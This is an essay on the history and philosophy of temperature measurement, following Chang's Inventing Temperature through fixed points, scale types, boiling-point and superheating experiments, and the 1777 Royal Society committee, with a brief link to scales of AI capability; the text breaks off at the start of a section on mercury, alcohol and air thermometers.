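# How temperature became measurable, and what its history offers to scales of AI capability

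## The problem of building the first thermometer

Thermometry, the measurement of temperature, began in the seventeenth century with glass tubes in which air, and later alcohol or mercury, expanded as it warmed. It took its modern form only in the mid-nineteenth century, when physicists developed thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, and could define temperature without relying on the behaviour of a particular substance. In the two centuries between, people built, sold and steadily improved thermometers with no settled theory of what the instruments measured. The best-known study of how they managed it is Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a work of history and philosophy of science. Its central puzzle is how anyone can check the first thermometer when there is no other to check it against.

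A thermometer maker today compares a new instrument with an older and better one, which a calibration laboratory has compared with a better one still. The first makers had no such reference. Edmond Halley, the English astronomer, complained in 1693 that workshops marked their thermometers only by "Standards kept by each particular Workman, without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, a set of New York University course slides on Chang's book). If one person's thermometer read 12 and another's read 40, they had no way to tell whether their rooms were equally warm.

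Length is easier to measure than temperature. Anyone can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and three equal rods placed end to end are three times as long as one. In 1920, the physicist Norman Campbell called such magnitudes "fundamental" because people can measure them without measuring anything else first. He counted temperature among the "derived" magnitudes, which people can measure only through some other quantity, such as the volume of a column of mercury (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reviews his classification). Mixing two cups of water at 20 degrees does not make water at 40 degrees. Rudnyi (2025) points out in *The Problem of Coordination* that adding temperatures makes no physical sense, so nobody can build a temperature scale by adding units together.

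### The problem of nomic measurement

Chang calls the resulting difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for law). In the version that NYU's slides give, it has four steps. For temperature they run as follows:

1. An experimenter wants to know a quantity T, the temperature.
2. Nobody can observe T directly, so the experimenter infers it from something observable, X, such as the height of a liquid in a tube.
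3. The inference needs a law that connects the two, T = f(X).
4. To discover or test f by experiment, the experimenter needs values of X together with the values of T that belong to them. But f was supposed to supply the values of T.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls the same circularity the problem of coordination. He says nobody can answer the question "What counts as a measurement of temperature?" separately from the question "What is temperature?"

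The obvious attempts to break out of the circle fail in instructive ways. If a maker divides the height of a mercury column into equal degrees and then uses the instrument to test whether mercury expands evenly, mercury will expand by exactly the same amount for every degree, because that is how the maker defined a degree. Any other liquid would pass the same test on its own thermometer, even if it expanded unevenly, as long as it never shrank on warming.

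In a modern laboratory, a second thermometer filled with something else can often provide an independent check on the first. Allan Franklin and colleagues discussed in 1989 the case of a physicist who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated, which looks circular because the thermometer itself works by expansion. They answered that the physicist can first calibrate the mercury thermometer against one that works on a different principle, such as a gas thermometer that holds the volume constant and registers pressure. This is a good reply to the charge of circularity in that case, but it depends on somebody having already established that the gas thermometer is trustworthy. The first makers had no such instrument, because each candidate relied on its own unproven function f for converting readings to temperature.

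The modern theory of ideal gases favours gas thermometers over liquid ones, because in that theory the volume of a gas at constant pressure rises linearly with absolute temperature. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes why theory could not have settled the choice of thermometer at the time. To test whether a gas behaves as the theory requires, one needs a trustworthy thermometer, but to know which thermometer to trust, one needs to know which substance expands in the right way. A law about temperature cannot be tested until someone has decided how to assign numbers to temperatures.

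### The two-point scale

Makers did not wait for a solution. The recipe that became standard is short. Put the instrument in melting ice and mark the level of the liquid; put it in boiling water and mark the level again; divide the space between the marks into equal parts. Melting ice and boiling water serve here as fixed points, repeatable phenomena that people take always to occur at the same temperature. If V0 is the volume of the liquid at the lower mark, V100 its volume at the upper mark, and V its volume in whatever the user wants to measure, then the reading is

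t = 100 (V − V0) / (V100 − V0).

The formula rests on the simplest assumption about f, that temperature depends on volume along a straight line, t = aV + b. Two known points are just enough to fix a and b. In a tube of even bore, heights can stand in for volumes. If the liquid stands 40 millimetres above the bulb in ice and 240 millimetres above it in boiling water, each degree takes up 2 millimetres, and a level of 90 millimetres means 25 degrees.

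Some early makers used only one fixed point. The table of historical scales in NYU's slides lists a single point, either freezing or boiling water, for Robert Hooke (1663), Guillaume Amontons (1702), René de Réaumur (about 1730) and Joseph-Nicolas Delisle (1733). A maker with one point has to set the size of a degree another way, for instance as a fixed fraction of the liquid's volume V0 at that point, so that t = k (V − V0)/V0 for some agreed number k. Temperature is still a linear function of volume, but the slope no longer depends on a second fixed point.

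The two-point formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that ice always melts at one temperature and water always boils at another, whether in Paris or London, this winter or next. The second is that the liquid expands evenly between these two anchors, so that a rise from 0 to 50 on the scale represents as much warming as a rise from 50 to 100.

The two fixed points don't show that the liquid expands evenly, because infinitely many curves run through two points. A second maker could take the straight-line reading t and engrave t²/100 on the glass instead. His thermometer would also read 0 in ice and 100 in boiling water, and it would rank every pair of objects in the same order of hotness. But where the ordinary thermometer reads 50, his would read 25, and a buyer couldn't find out which was right by checking them at the fixed points. This problem occurred in practice, when mercury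 and alcohol thermometers that their makers had matched at both ends gave different readings in the middle.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The two assumptions require different amounts of information from the instrument. A classification of scales published by the psychologist S. S. Stevens in 1946 makes this difference precise. Stevens sorted scales by which changes to the numbers preserve all the information about the things measured. Three of his types matter for temperature.

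- On an ordinal scale only the order has meaning: this bath is hotter than that one. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, from 1 to 10, is of this kind.
- On an interval scale differences have meaning as well: the step from 20 to 30 °C is the same step as that from 30 to 40 °C. One may multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, and this is how Celsius turns into Fahrenheit (°F = 9/5 × °C + 32).
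- On a ratio scale the zero is not arbitrary, and ratios have meaning too. The kelvin scale is an example. Only multiplication by a positive constant leaves its information intact.

For example, 20, 30 and 40 °C become 68, 86 and 104 °F, and the two steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each. On the rival maker's squared scale they become 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the order but makes the steps 5 and 7. Ratios change even between Celsius and Fahrenheit. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the ratio of their temperatures is 2 only in Celsius. It is about 1.63 in Fahrenheit (140 to 86) and about 1.10 in kelvins. The Celsius and Fahrenheit ratios depend on where somebody chose to put zero.

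A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter but gives no meaningful number for the difference. It provides only an ordinal scale, which is enough to test whether an anchor is constant. A maker can stand a sealed tube of alcohol in melting ice in January, scratch the glass at the level of the liquid, and repeat the trial in July. If the alcohol returns to the scratch, the ice melted at the same temperature both times. This inference requires that the level depend only on temperature and rise whenever temperature rises. The size of the rise doesn't matter, so the rival maker with his squared scale would reach the same conclusion.

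Facts about order, however many, cannot establish even expansion, because it is a claim about equal differences. Makers could hope to find their anchors with instruments that registered only order. For the thermometer, the problem of nomic measurement can therefore be narrowed to what justified makers in treating equal spaces between the anchors as equal steps of temperature.

### Heat and temperature

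Part of the trouble was that the makers lacked a clear idea of which quantity should rise by equal amounts from one step of the scale to the next. Temperature is how hot a body is, and it determines which way heat flows when two bodies touch. Heat is what flows, and its amount depends on how much matter there is as well as how hot it is, so a bathtub of lukewarm water melts far more ice than a cup of boiling water.

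Rudnyi credits work with thermometers in this period with helping to separate the concepts of heat and temperature, which prepared the way for thermodynamics. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that people could tell thermometers from thermoscopes only thanks to the work of the Scottish chemist Joseph Black, around 1760. On that account, many earlier owners of instruments with engraved degrees could not show that they had more than a thermoscope. The link to Black makes sense, because claiming that two steps of temperature are equal requires something besides the thermometer to compare them by, and portions of heat were a natural candidate. But whether equal portions of heat always raise a body's temperature by equal steps also has to be tested.

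### Definition, convention or discovery

Philosophers disagree about what kind of mistake, if any, the rival maker with the squared scale has made.

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it, a view known as operationalism. Taken strictly, this makes temperature measured with mercury and temperature measured with alcohol two different quantities, each correct on its own terms, so Bridgman would have denied that building the first thermometer posed a problem. Critics objected that his view makes every instrument automatically reliable and multiplies concepts without end. Bridgman conceded that people may use a single name as long as different operations give the same result within experimental error, but this helps little where the results differ.

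In 1896 the Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach argued instead that there is no fact about which fluid expands more evenly until people choose one as the standard, because before then the phrase "equal intervals of temperature" does not apply to anything. In the crude form of this view, called conventionalism, any instrument will do. A subtler form, which NYU's slides distinguish from it, recommends whichever instrument makes the laws of thermal physics simplest. Mach's point about meaning is hard to dismiss, and the squared scale illustrates it well. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a serious drawback. People have tended to choose measurement standards on empirical grounds and have later replaced them with others they judged more accurate, although no standard could be more accurate than another if the choice were arbitrary.

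Realists hold that temperature has a value whether or not anyone measures it, and that at most one of several conflicting thermometers can be right. Realism explains why people speak of errors in a thermometer and work to reduce them. But the problem of nomic measurement is most severe for realists, because they must explain how anyone could find out which f is correct.

Chang looks for a solution in what the experimenters actually did. He argues that they started from standards they knew to be imperfect and used the results to correct those standards, a process he calls epistemic iteration. Chang is the Hans Rausing Professor of History and Philosophy of Science at Cambridge. His book *Inventing Temperature* was joint winner of the 2006 Lakatos Award for work in the philosophy of science, according to Google Play's *Hasok Chang* page. Donald Gillies, who reviewed it for the British Journal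 for the Philosophy of Science, called it the most important book on its subject since Bridgman's 1927 book.

The book made thermometry a case study in the theory of knowledge because it shows how people obtained reliable numbers, for a quantity that everybody now takes for granted, without a secure starting point. Researchers in other fields have since recognised their own difficulties in it. Barwich and Chang (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that measurements by the human senses face the same problem of coordination, and *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* attributes the slow progress of psychological theory partly to a failure to recognise this problem. People who measure AI systems now read the book because they still lack what Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calls a good y-axis, an interval scale on which one more unit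 always means the same gain in capability, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in hotness.

Chang's chapters follow the order in which the practical difficulties arise. He begins with the fixed points, moves on to the choice of fluid and to temperatures at which the fluid in ordinary thermometers freezes or boils, and only then turns to the absolute scale.

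## From sensation to fixed points, 1600 to 1777

Before thermoscopes came into use in the early seventeenth century, people judged hot and cold by touch, which is good enough to rank most things by hotness. A kettle feels hotter than a bath, and a bath feels hotter than snow. People had reason to trust thermoscopes because the instruments mostly agreed with such judgements. The air or liquid inside expanded on days that felt warm and shrank on days that felt cold.

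In some cases sensation and the thermoscope disagreed, and people sided with the thermoscope. NYU's slides describe the simplest case. Someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a lukewarm basin. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope stands at the same level on both sides of the basin.

A deep cellar produces the same conflict over a year, feeling warm to a visitor who comes in from the frost and cool to one who comes in from the summer sun. Between August 1783 and June 1785, the last of the four Cassinis who directed the Paris Observatory went down the 210 steps to its cellars almost every day to find out whether the temperature there really changed. He kept the bulb of his thermometer in a pot of fine sand so that his visits would not disturb it. *Difficulties and Refinements*, a chapter of Middleton's *A History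 of the Thermometer*, gives the extremes as 9.06 and 9.28 degrees on Réaumur's scale, or about 11.3 and 11.6 °C. The temperature hardly changed, so the difference visitors felt came from the state of their own skin.

People accepted the thermoscope because it agreed with touch, and then used it to correct touch, which seems to undermine their reason for trusting it. Chang answers with what he calls the principle of respect. The later standard is not deduced from the earlier one and may even contradict it in places, provided that the two agree sufficiently overall. He admits that "sufficient" describes an intention to respect the earlier standard as far as is plausible, so the principle sets no limit on how many disagreements are acceptable. The case of the two hands is easy to decide, though, because the same basin of water feels different to each hand, while the thermoscope gives a single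 reading.

### Testing an anchor without a scale

Faults in the instrument can spoil the trial, repeated in winter and summer, of a tube marked with a scratch and placed in melting ice. Early thermoscopes were open to the air, so air pressure as well as heat moved the liquid, which could stand at different levels in the same ice on a stormy day and a fair one. Sealing the tube prevents this. Alcohol also varies from bottle to bottle, but this doesn't matter if the experimenter uses the same sealed tube in every trial.

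The physician George Martine tested whether ice melts at the same temperature in different places by exchanging thermometers with people across nine degrees of latitude. Other writers had questioned whether the melting point was constant, but he came away with no doubt that it was. A test like his gives stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. If the liquid returns to its mark every time, either the melting point is constant or changes in the ice and the instrument keep cancelling out, which becomes less believable with each new place and tube. If the liquid does not return to its mark, the experimenter still has to find out whether the ice or the instrument caused the difference.

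The Royal Society of London at first tried to do without fixed points. In October 1663 its Fellows discussed putting four thermometers in cellars and thought it "sufficient to know what mark they stood at then". *Seventeenth Century Developments*, another of Middleton's chapters, recounts that two weeks later Robert Hooke showed them several alcohol thermometers that agreed at the figure 8, and they decided to keep one as a standard and adjust the others to it. But a single standard thermometer can break, and a workshop in another city cannot use it. Part of Halley's complaint in 1693 was that nobody had shown how to make two thermometers agree without comparing them with each other. A fixed point solves the problem if makers everywhere can reproduce it from a description.

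### Cellars, butter and blood

About twenty proposals for fixed points date from 1600 to 1771. Some relied on the weather. The Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in Florence, used the most severe winter cold and the greatest summer heat, and Otto von Guericke, the German inventor of the air pump, used the first night frost. The 1797 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* dismissed the "great sunshine heats of Florence" as too variable, which anyone could have confirmed by observing a sealed thermoscope for a few years.

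Halley, Philippe de la Hire and Jacques-Barthélemy Micheli du Crest all proposed using the temperature of deep cellars as a fixed point. Cassini eventually showed that the temperature in a deep cellar stayed constant to a fraction of a degree, but the fixed point was hard to reproduce elsewhere. A maker in London would have had to carry his thermometers to the cellars of the Paris Observatory or use another cellar, and he had no reason to expect the same temperature in both. According to the 1810 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, starting the scale at the temperature of an underground place was so inconvenient that the idea soon went out of favour.

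Other proposed fixed points used substances that were easier to carry. Robert Boyle suggested the temperature at which oil of aniseed congeals (about 1665), and Joachim Dalencé the melting point of butter (1688). The *Britannica* still listed congealing wax in 1771. Each of these substances is a mixture, so two samples of butter, for example, may soften at different temperatures. Halley preferred the boiling point of alcohol, which had the same defect because it depends on how much water the alcohol contains. He knew this, and recommended the boiling point as a test of the strength of spirits.

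Blood heat was convenient because every maker could use his own body as the reference. But it differs a little between people and rises with fever, and makers eventually gave it up. About 1727, John Fowler relied more directly on sensation, taking as his upper point the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

Water remained, but Halley distrusted its freezing point because he thought it could vary considerably. He was partly right, since undisturbed water can cool well below the melting point of ice before it starts to freeze. Hooke had set his zero where distilled water just begins to freeze, which is less reliable than the point where ice melts. A mixture of ice and water stays at one temperature while the ice melts, and by 1760 thermometer makers almost everywhere had kept the lower fixed point by using melting ice instead of freezing water.

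Hooke's scale, published in his *Micrographia*, shows how a maker could set a scale with only this one anchor. He built a small metal cylinder two inches deep and fixed to its top a glass tube with a tenth of its diameter. Two inches of the tube therefore held a hundredth as much liquid as the cylinder. He divided those two inches into ten parts, each holding a thousandth of the cylinder's volume. Then he filled the cylinder with the same alcohol as the thermometer, warmed both together, and scratched the thermometer's stem each time the alcohol in the cylinder had expanded by another thousandth or a known number of thousandths. A later historian calculated that each of his degrees was about 1.1 or 1.2 °C. The method needs no second anchor, but it works only if all makers use identical alcohol, which they had no way to guarantee.

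### The scales of Newton, Fahrenheit and Celsius

Three scales of the early eighteenth century show how boiling water moved from being something people measured to being something they measured by.

| | Newton, 1701 | Fahrenheit, 1724 | Celsius, 1742 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest salt and ice mixture | not used | 0 | not used |
| Melting or freezing water | 0 | 32 | 100 |
| Heat of the human body | 12 | 96 | not used |
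| Boiling water | 33 to 34 | 212 | 0 |

According to *Newton's Scala Graduum Caloris. A Numerical Simulation*, Isaac Newton used a linseed oil thermometer, which worked until the oil caught fire. Later writers have disagreed about his fixed points. The 1810 *Britannica* credited him with choosing freezing and boiling water, while NYU's slides list melting snow and blood heat. His list of temperatures includes all of these, and he gave boiling water two values, 33 when it begins to boil and 34 or slightly more when it boils vigorously.

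Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, an instrument maker working in Holland, wrote that he took up thermometry after reading that the French physicist Guillaume Amontons had found water to boil at a fixed degree of heat. He wanted to see this "beautiful phenomenon of nature" for himself. His 1724 paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, *Experimenta circa gradum caloris liquorum nonnullorum ebullientium instituta*, reported the boiling points of five liquids on a mercury thermometer. Alcohol boiled at 176, rain water at 212 and oil of vitriol (sulphuric acid) at 546. His scale ran from the greatest cold he could make with ice, water and salt to the blood heat of a healthy man, with 48 in the middle, so the 212 for water was a measurement and not part of the scale's definition. English makers later dropped blood heat and the salt mixture and defined the scale by melting ice at 32 and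 boiling water at 212.

Fahrenheit also reported that volatile oils began to boil at a fixed degree but then grew steadily hotter as they boiled, perhaps because their lighter parts escaped first. He suspected that the boiling temperatures of his other liquids, except water and alcohol, would also vary if one boiled enough of them for long enough.

The Swedish astronomer Anders Celsius tested his fixed points more thoroughly than anyone before him. He had compared thermometers since 1722 and found none reliable. Uppsala University's *History of the Celsius temperature scale* describes the experiments in his 1742 paper, "Observations of two persistent degrees on a thermometer". He confirmed that the freezing point did not change with latitude or air pressure. The boiling point did change with pressure, so he measured the change and gave a rule to correct for it. His results agree very well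 with modern ones.

Celsius numbered his scale downwards, with 0 for boiling and 100 for freezing, so that ordinary winters needed no negative numbers. Swedish astronomers and instrument makers reversed it after his death in 1744, which did not affect what he had shown about the fixed points. Nobody can say with confidence who reversed it first.

Agreement on which fixed points to use came slowly. By the middle of the century, some makers mounted their tubes on wide boards with more than a dozen scales side by side, and *The Search for Rational Scales*, also by Middleton, mentions a 1754 thermometer in Utrecht with eighteen. To convert between these scales, a user needed to know where each one put its fixed points, but the boiling point of water was surprisingly ill-defined.

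### How hot is boiling water?

In the 1750s George Adams, who became instrument maker to George III, made a thermometer marked with two boiling points. He engraved "begins to boyle" at about 204 °F and "water boyles vehemently" at 212 °F. The frame survives in the Science Museum in London. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) traces the idea of two boiling points to Newton, whose two values for boiling water differ by between 5 and 8 °F.

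Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan businessman and naturalist, at first held a similar view. He wrote that water gains more than a degree between the start of boiling and its most violent stage. In further trials he found a range from about 95 °C, when the water hisses, to 100 °C at a full boil. He was not satisfied with this answer, and in 1772, when his treatise on the atmosphere was already going to press, he added a fifteen-chapter supplement on the heat of boiling water. *De Luc's work on boiling*, one of the University of Cambridge pages that Chang wrote to accompany his own experiments, describes the supplement step by step.

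De Luc began by defining true boiling as the process in which the thin layer of water next to the heat source takes in as much heat as it can hold, turns into vapour and rises as bubbles. He wanted the temperature of that layer, but no thermometer would fit inside it, so he had to find it indirectly.

He first heated water in a metal vessel that stood in a bath of oil. The middle of the water reached 100 °C only when the oil was at 150 °C or more, so the layer against the metal had to be somewhere in between. He then let small drops of water fall into hot oil, and from the temperature at which they exploded into vapour he estimated that the layer was at about 112 °C. This result was strange enough that he tried again with a larger body of water, heating it slowly in a flask whose neck was only a centimetre wide, so that little heat escaped from the surface. Occasional huge bubbles formed,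 some of which threw water out of the flask, while the water's temperature moved between 100 °C and a little over 103 °C. After part of the water had gone, the rest settled to a steadier boil at 101.9 °C.

By now De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water appear to boil at a temperature too low for true boiling. Ordinary water contains a good deal of air, which comes out as small bubbles when the water warms. Water evaporates into these bubbles, so they swell and rise as they would in boiling. To remove the air, he boiled the water for a long time, sealed it hot in a glass tube, and let it cool. The water shrank as it cooled, leaving an empty space into which more air escaped. Shaking the tube drove out still more. Water treated in this way boiled steadily only when the surrounding oil was at 140 °C.

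But De Luc did not know whether the water itself had reached 140 °C, and putting a thermometer in to check let air back into the water. He had to seal the thermometer in first and then shake the air out. This took four weeks of shaking, during which he hardly put the flask down: "I ate, I read, I wrote, I saw my friends, I took my walks". At ordinary atmospheric pressure, the purified water reached 112.2 °C and then exploded. In a vacuum, where ordinary water boils at room temperature, it stayed liquid at 97.5 °C.

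The figure agreed closely with his estimate from the drops in oil, but it made De Luc's problem harder. Ordinary water boiled at a fairly steady temperature, but by his definition it was not truly boiling. Removing the air brought it closer to the definition but left it with no steady temperature. Chang finds six different behaviours in De Luc's pages, from the hissing of a kettle to explosion, and thinks De Luc never decided which of them was boiling. The obvious choice for a thermometer maker was the common boiling seen in kitchens, but this meant that one of the thermometer's two fixed points was defined by impure water.

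### The superheating race

Heating a liquid above its normal boiling point without boiling it is now called superheating. Few people seem to have known of De Luc's results in his lifetime, but in the nineteenth century others found more ways to superheat liquids. The temperatures below come from De Luc's trials, NYU's slides and the University of Cambridge's *The superheating race*.

| Experimenter | Year | Conditions | Temperature of liquid water |
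|---|---|---|---|
| De Luc | 1772 | Air shaken out for four weeks | 112.2 °C |
| Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac | 1812 | Ordinary glass vessel | 101.232 °C |
| François Marcet | 1842 | Glass treated with hot sulphuric acid | over 105 °C |
| François Donny | 1846 | Airless water in a special apparatus | 137 °C |
| Louis Dufour | 1861 | Drops floating in other liquids | 178 °C |
| Georg Krebs | 1869 | Donny's method, improved | about 200 °C |

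Gay-Lussac's result was less extreme than these others, but it mattered most to thermometer makers because he had done nothing unusual to the water. It boiled at 100.000 °C in a metal vessel and more than a degree higher in a glass one. When he threw powdered glass into the glass vessel, the temperature fell to 100.329 °C, and iron filings brought it down to 100.000 °C. He concluded that water clings to glass, which delays boiling. Marcet's experiments supported this conclusion. When he coated the inside of a glass vessel with shellac, to which water adheres less, the water boiled at 99.67 °C.

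Dufour's drops were hard to fit into that explanation. They touched no solid wall, and he had not removed the air, yet they reached 178 °C. He argued that contact with a solid surface triggers boiling. Others attributed boiling to trapped pockets of gas, small solid particles, or rough surfaces that water does not wet. These explanations overlap more than their supporters allowed. In each, bubbles need somewhere to start, and superheating occurs when the experimenter has removed such places.

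As a physics student, Chang had never heard of such effects, and at first he wondered whether the old experimenters had made mistakes. So in 2004 and again in 2007 he repeated their work in the chemistry department of University College London. With ordinary heating, the boiling temperature varied by more than 3 °C between vessels, and was lowest in metal, higher in glass and highest in some ceramics. It was also lower in a water-repellent vessel, or with boiling chips, the small grains that chemists add to liquids to prevent sudden, violent boiling. When he heated water slowly, as De Luc had, it reached 103 or 104 °C. When he first removed the dissolved gas, by a quicker method than shaking, the water reached 108 or 109 °C before it exploded.

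Chang's notes on the slow heating, also on the University of Cambridge site, report that water in his flasks could boil quietly at 102 or 103 °C for as long as he cared to watch. A burst of large bubbles cooled it, but never to anywhere near 100 °C. These observations count against the idea that any disturbance would send superheated water back to its normal boiling point, and he found no evidence that 100 °C was more stable than other temperatures.

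The experimenters showed that water does not always boil at 100 °C, using thermometers whose makers had assumed that it does. The result stands, though this seems absurd, because the comparison needs only a thermoscope. If mercury in a tube rises higher when water boils in a glass vessel than in a metal one under the same atmospheric pressure, the two boiling temperatures differ, whatever numbers are engraved on the stem. The assumption of a fixed boiling point affects only the measured size of the difference, and only slightly. If a maker had set his 100 in a vessel where water boiled a degree too hot, each of his degrees would have been about one per cent too large.

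### The Royal Society committee

In 1776 the Royal Society appointed seven men to recommend how thermometer makers should set the fixed points. Henry Cavendish, the physicist and chemist, chaired the committee. The other members were De Luc, who by then lived in England, the physician William Heberden, the Astronomer Royal Nevil Maskelyne, Alexander Aubert, Samuel Horsley and Joseph Planta. *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society*, published in the *Philosophical Transactions* of 1777, describes their results in enough detail for a reader to rebuild the apparatus.

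They had trouble with the upper fixed point. They collected thermometers by several makers and put them in steam from boiling water when the barometer stood at 30.1 inches. The readings averaged 213.1 °F, and the highest was 3¼ degrees above the lowest. They identified two main causes of these differences.

One was air pressure. Makers had never agreed on the barometer reading at which to mark the boiling point. By De Luc's rule, a rise from 29½ to 30½ inches, well within the range of ordinary weather, raises the boiling point by 1.59 °F.

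The other was the mercury in the stem. Suppose a maker dips only the bulb and the lowest part of the tube into boiling water, so that a column 180 degrees long stands above the surface and is 100 degrees cooler than the bulb. Mercury in glass expands by 1/11,500 of its volume for each degree Fahrenheit. If he pushes the whole thermometer under, the column lengthens by 180 × 100/11,500, or about 1.6 degrees. Two careful makers could differ by that much just because one dipped his thermometers deeper.

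The committee used tall covered pots to keep the thermometer's stem as hot as its bulb. The pots had a hole in the lid for the thermometer and a short chimney for the steam. A loose tin plate on the chimney kept air out without letting pressure build up. The committee used these pots to compare two ways to find the boiling point, with the bulb a few inches under the water and with the bulb only in the steam above it.

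With the bulb in the water, the speed of boiling seldom changed the reading by more than a tenth of a degree, which was evidence against the two boiling points on Adams's thermometer. The reading rose by about 0.06 degrees for every extra inch of water above the bulb, half the rise expected from the added pressure under the barometer rule. It sometimes also rose when there was more water below the bulb, which they could not explain. If the fire reached the sides of the pot, fast boiling gave lower readings than slow boiling, the reverse of what Adams and De Luc had reported. The largest difference between readings of the same thermometer on the same day was half a degree.

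In steam, nearly all of this variation disappeared. The speed of boiling, the depth of the pot and the amount of water made no difference above a tenth of a degree. The committee suspected that steam might be cooler near the top of a pot, so they drilled two holes in the side of a very tall one and placed the thermometer bulb 3 inches and then 21 inches below the lid, but saw no difference. On average, the thermometers read 0.48 degrees lower in steam than in water.

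Readings in steam still varied from day to day after correction for the barometer. They usually agreed to within a quarter of a degree, but one thermometer was once out by 0.65 degrees. "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to", the committee wrote. On days when one thermometer stood high, the others generally did too, which suggested a cause outside the instruments, but the amounts by which they varied did not match well enough for the water to be the whole cause.

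The committee recommended putting the bulb in steam, in a closed pot, with the barometer at 29.8 inches. It also allowed two methods with the bulb in water. One used the same kind of pot with the barometer at 29½ inches, to make up for the difference between water and steam. The other, close to De Luc's own practice, used an open vessel, with rags around the stem and boiling water poured over them. A maker who did not want to wait for the right weather could use a table of corrections. At 29 inches, for example, the pressure is 0.8 inches low, so the water boils about 1.27 degrees too cool, which is 7 thousandths of the 180 degrees between the ice and steam marks. If those marks are 11 inches apart on the tube, the maker puts the 212 mark 7 thousandths of 11 inches, or 0.077 inches, above the observed level.

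The committee chose the figure of 29.8 for convenience. A figure of 29.4 would have matched the average of existing thermometers, but those thermometers disagreed so much that the committee saw little point in matching them. It preferred a height nearer the usual barometer reading, so that makers would need the corrections less often. It settled on exactly 29.8 because the new boiling point would then be three-quarters of a degree above De Luc's on his own scale, an easy fraction to remember.

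This care made little difference to measurements of air temperature. An error at the upper fixed point shrinks steadily toward the lower one, so a thermometer that is wrong by 1½ degrees at 212 °F is wrong by half a degree at 92 °F and by a quarter of a degree at 62 °F. The committee said that the error mattered only in precise experiments and in measurements of hot liquids.

### Why steam worked

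Cavendish had an unpublished theory of why steam is steadier in temperature than the water it comes from. He held that water touching steam or air turns into steam as soon as it is slightly above a certain temperature. Water that touches neither can become much hotter, as De Luc had found. When a bubble rises through this overheated water, the water around it evaporates into it. Evaporation takes up a great deal of heat, so the film of water next to the bubble cools to the boiling point, and the steam leaves at that temperature however hot the rest of the water is.

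In a letter of February 1777, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, De Luc objected that steam and water mix so thoroughly in the pot that each must affect the other's temperature. Cavendish would have needed to calculate how fast evaporation cools a bubble compared with how fast the hot water warms it, which he could not do. De Luc also asked what stops the steam from cooling further once it has left the water. Cavendish simply asserted that pure steam turns back into water the moment it falls below the boiling point, but De Luc had seen steam cool in the neck of a small vessel without condensing.

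They did not resolve the argument. De Luc proposed that they "proceed with immediate tests without dwelling on causes", and he signed the report because the steam readings were steadier than he had expected. Sixty-five years later, Marcet supplied better evidence for Cavendish's first claim. He heated water to more than 105 °C and found that the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100 °C, though that was still a larger difference than the committee would have liked.

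Later experiments contradicted Cavendish's second claim. In 1880 and 1881 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken, who wanted to understand the fogs of industrial towns, let steam from a boiler into a large glass vessel. A dense white cloud formed in ordinary air, but he saw no fog when he had first filtered the air through cotton wool, although the steam had cooled just as much. Vapour needs something to condense on, and in ordinary air it condenses on dust. Without dust, it can cool below the boiling point and remain vapour, as De Luc had suspected.

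This explains how steam keeps its temperature in practice. When it begins to cool in the presence of dust or a wet surface, some of it condenses, releasing the heat absorbed in evaporation and warming the rest. Chang concludes that Cavendish was right about steam only because he always worked in dusty air. But the committee gave instructions to drive the air out of the pot, which must have removed much of the dust too. Chang suggests that the surface of the boiling water may have kept the method working, and asks how far up a tall pot its influence could reach. Steam could also condense on the metal walls and the thermometer bulb. Condensation warms a cool bulb until it reaches the temperature of the steam, so the thermometer itself probably helped to keep the steam's temperature steady.

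### What makers contributed and what nature contributed

Chang concludes that people partly manufacture fixed points rather than simply finding them in nature. The committee did this by removing the causes of variation it could, such as the cool mercury in the stem, and writing a table of corrections for those it could only measure, such as the weather. It carried on without explaining the small differences between days.

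Eighteenth-century chemists were also lucky. Water normally contains dissolved air, and most vessels are slightly dirty or rough, so water in an ordinary pot boils close to its usual temperature without special preparation. The air is also almost always dusty. A careful chemist regards these conditions as contamination, but they kept the fixed point stable. If chemists had routinely worked with purified water in spotless glass, they would have had great difficulty finding a boiling point worth standardising.

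The boiling point was only partly an invention. Makers chose the pressure, the pot, the position of the bulb and the number 212, but they could not choose whether different thermometers in different pots would then agree to within a quarter of a degree. Fahrenheit could have written equally strict rules for volatile oils, but their temperature would still have climbed as they boiled, and no rule could have made the summer sun constant for the Florentines.

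Aitken defined the boiling point, without reference to bubbles, as the temperature at which water evaporates into an atmosphere of its own vapour at standard pressure. This definition correctly identifies the part that nature fixes, because at a given pressure there is one temperature at which evaporation and condensation balance where water and steam meet. Steam in a closed pot keeps a thermometer close to that temperature. Liquid water can depart from it by many degrees when it has no vapour to evaporate into, which is why De Luc could not find the fixed point inside his flask.

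The committee had no such definition, and some of its beliefs about matter were wrong. Chemists of the time thought that a material called phlogiston escaped from things when they burned, and the committee tested whether substances that readily give it up would change the temperature of the steam. They added sulphur compounds and rusty iron filings and saw no effect. Chemists abandoned phlogiston within a few decades, but makers kept putting their thermometers in steam, and in 1842 Marcet described the practice as universal.

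## Choosing between mercury, alcohol and air, 1739 to 1847

Thermometers with good fixed points agreed at the two ends of the scale but not in between. Norton's *Eighteenth-Century Development of Temperature Scales* dates this discovery to 1739, when Réaumur realised that alcohol and mercury scales do not coincide because the two liquids expand differently. The figures below, from NYU's slides, give the readings of three thermometers marked in melting ice and boiling water, then placed together in baths of intermediate heat.

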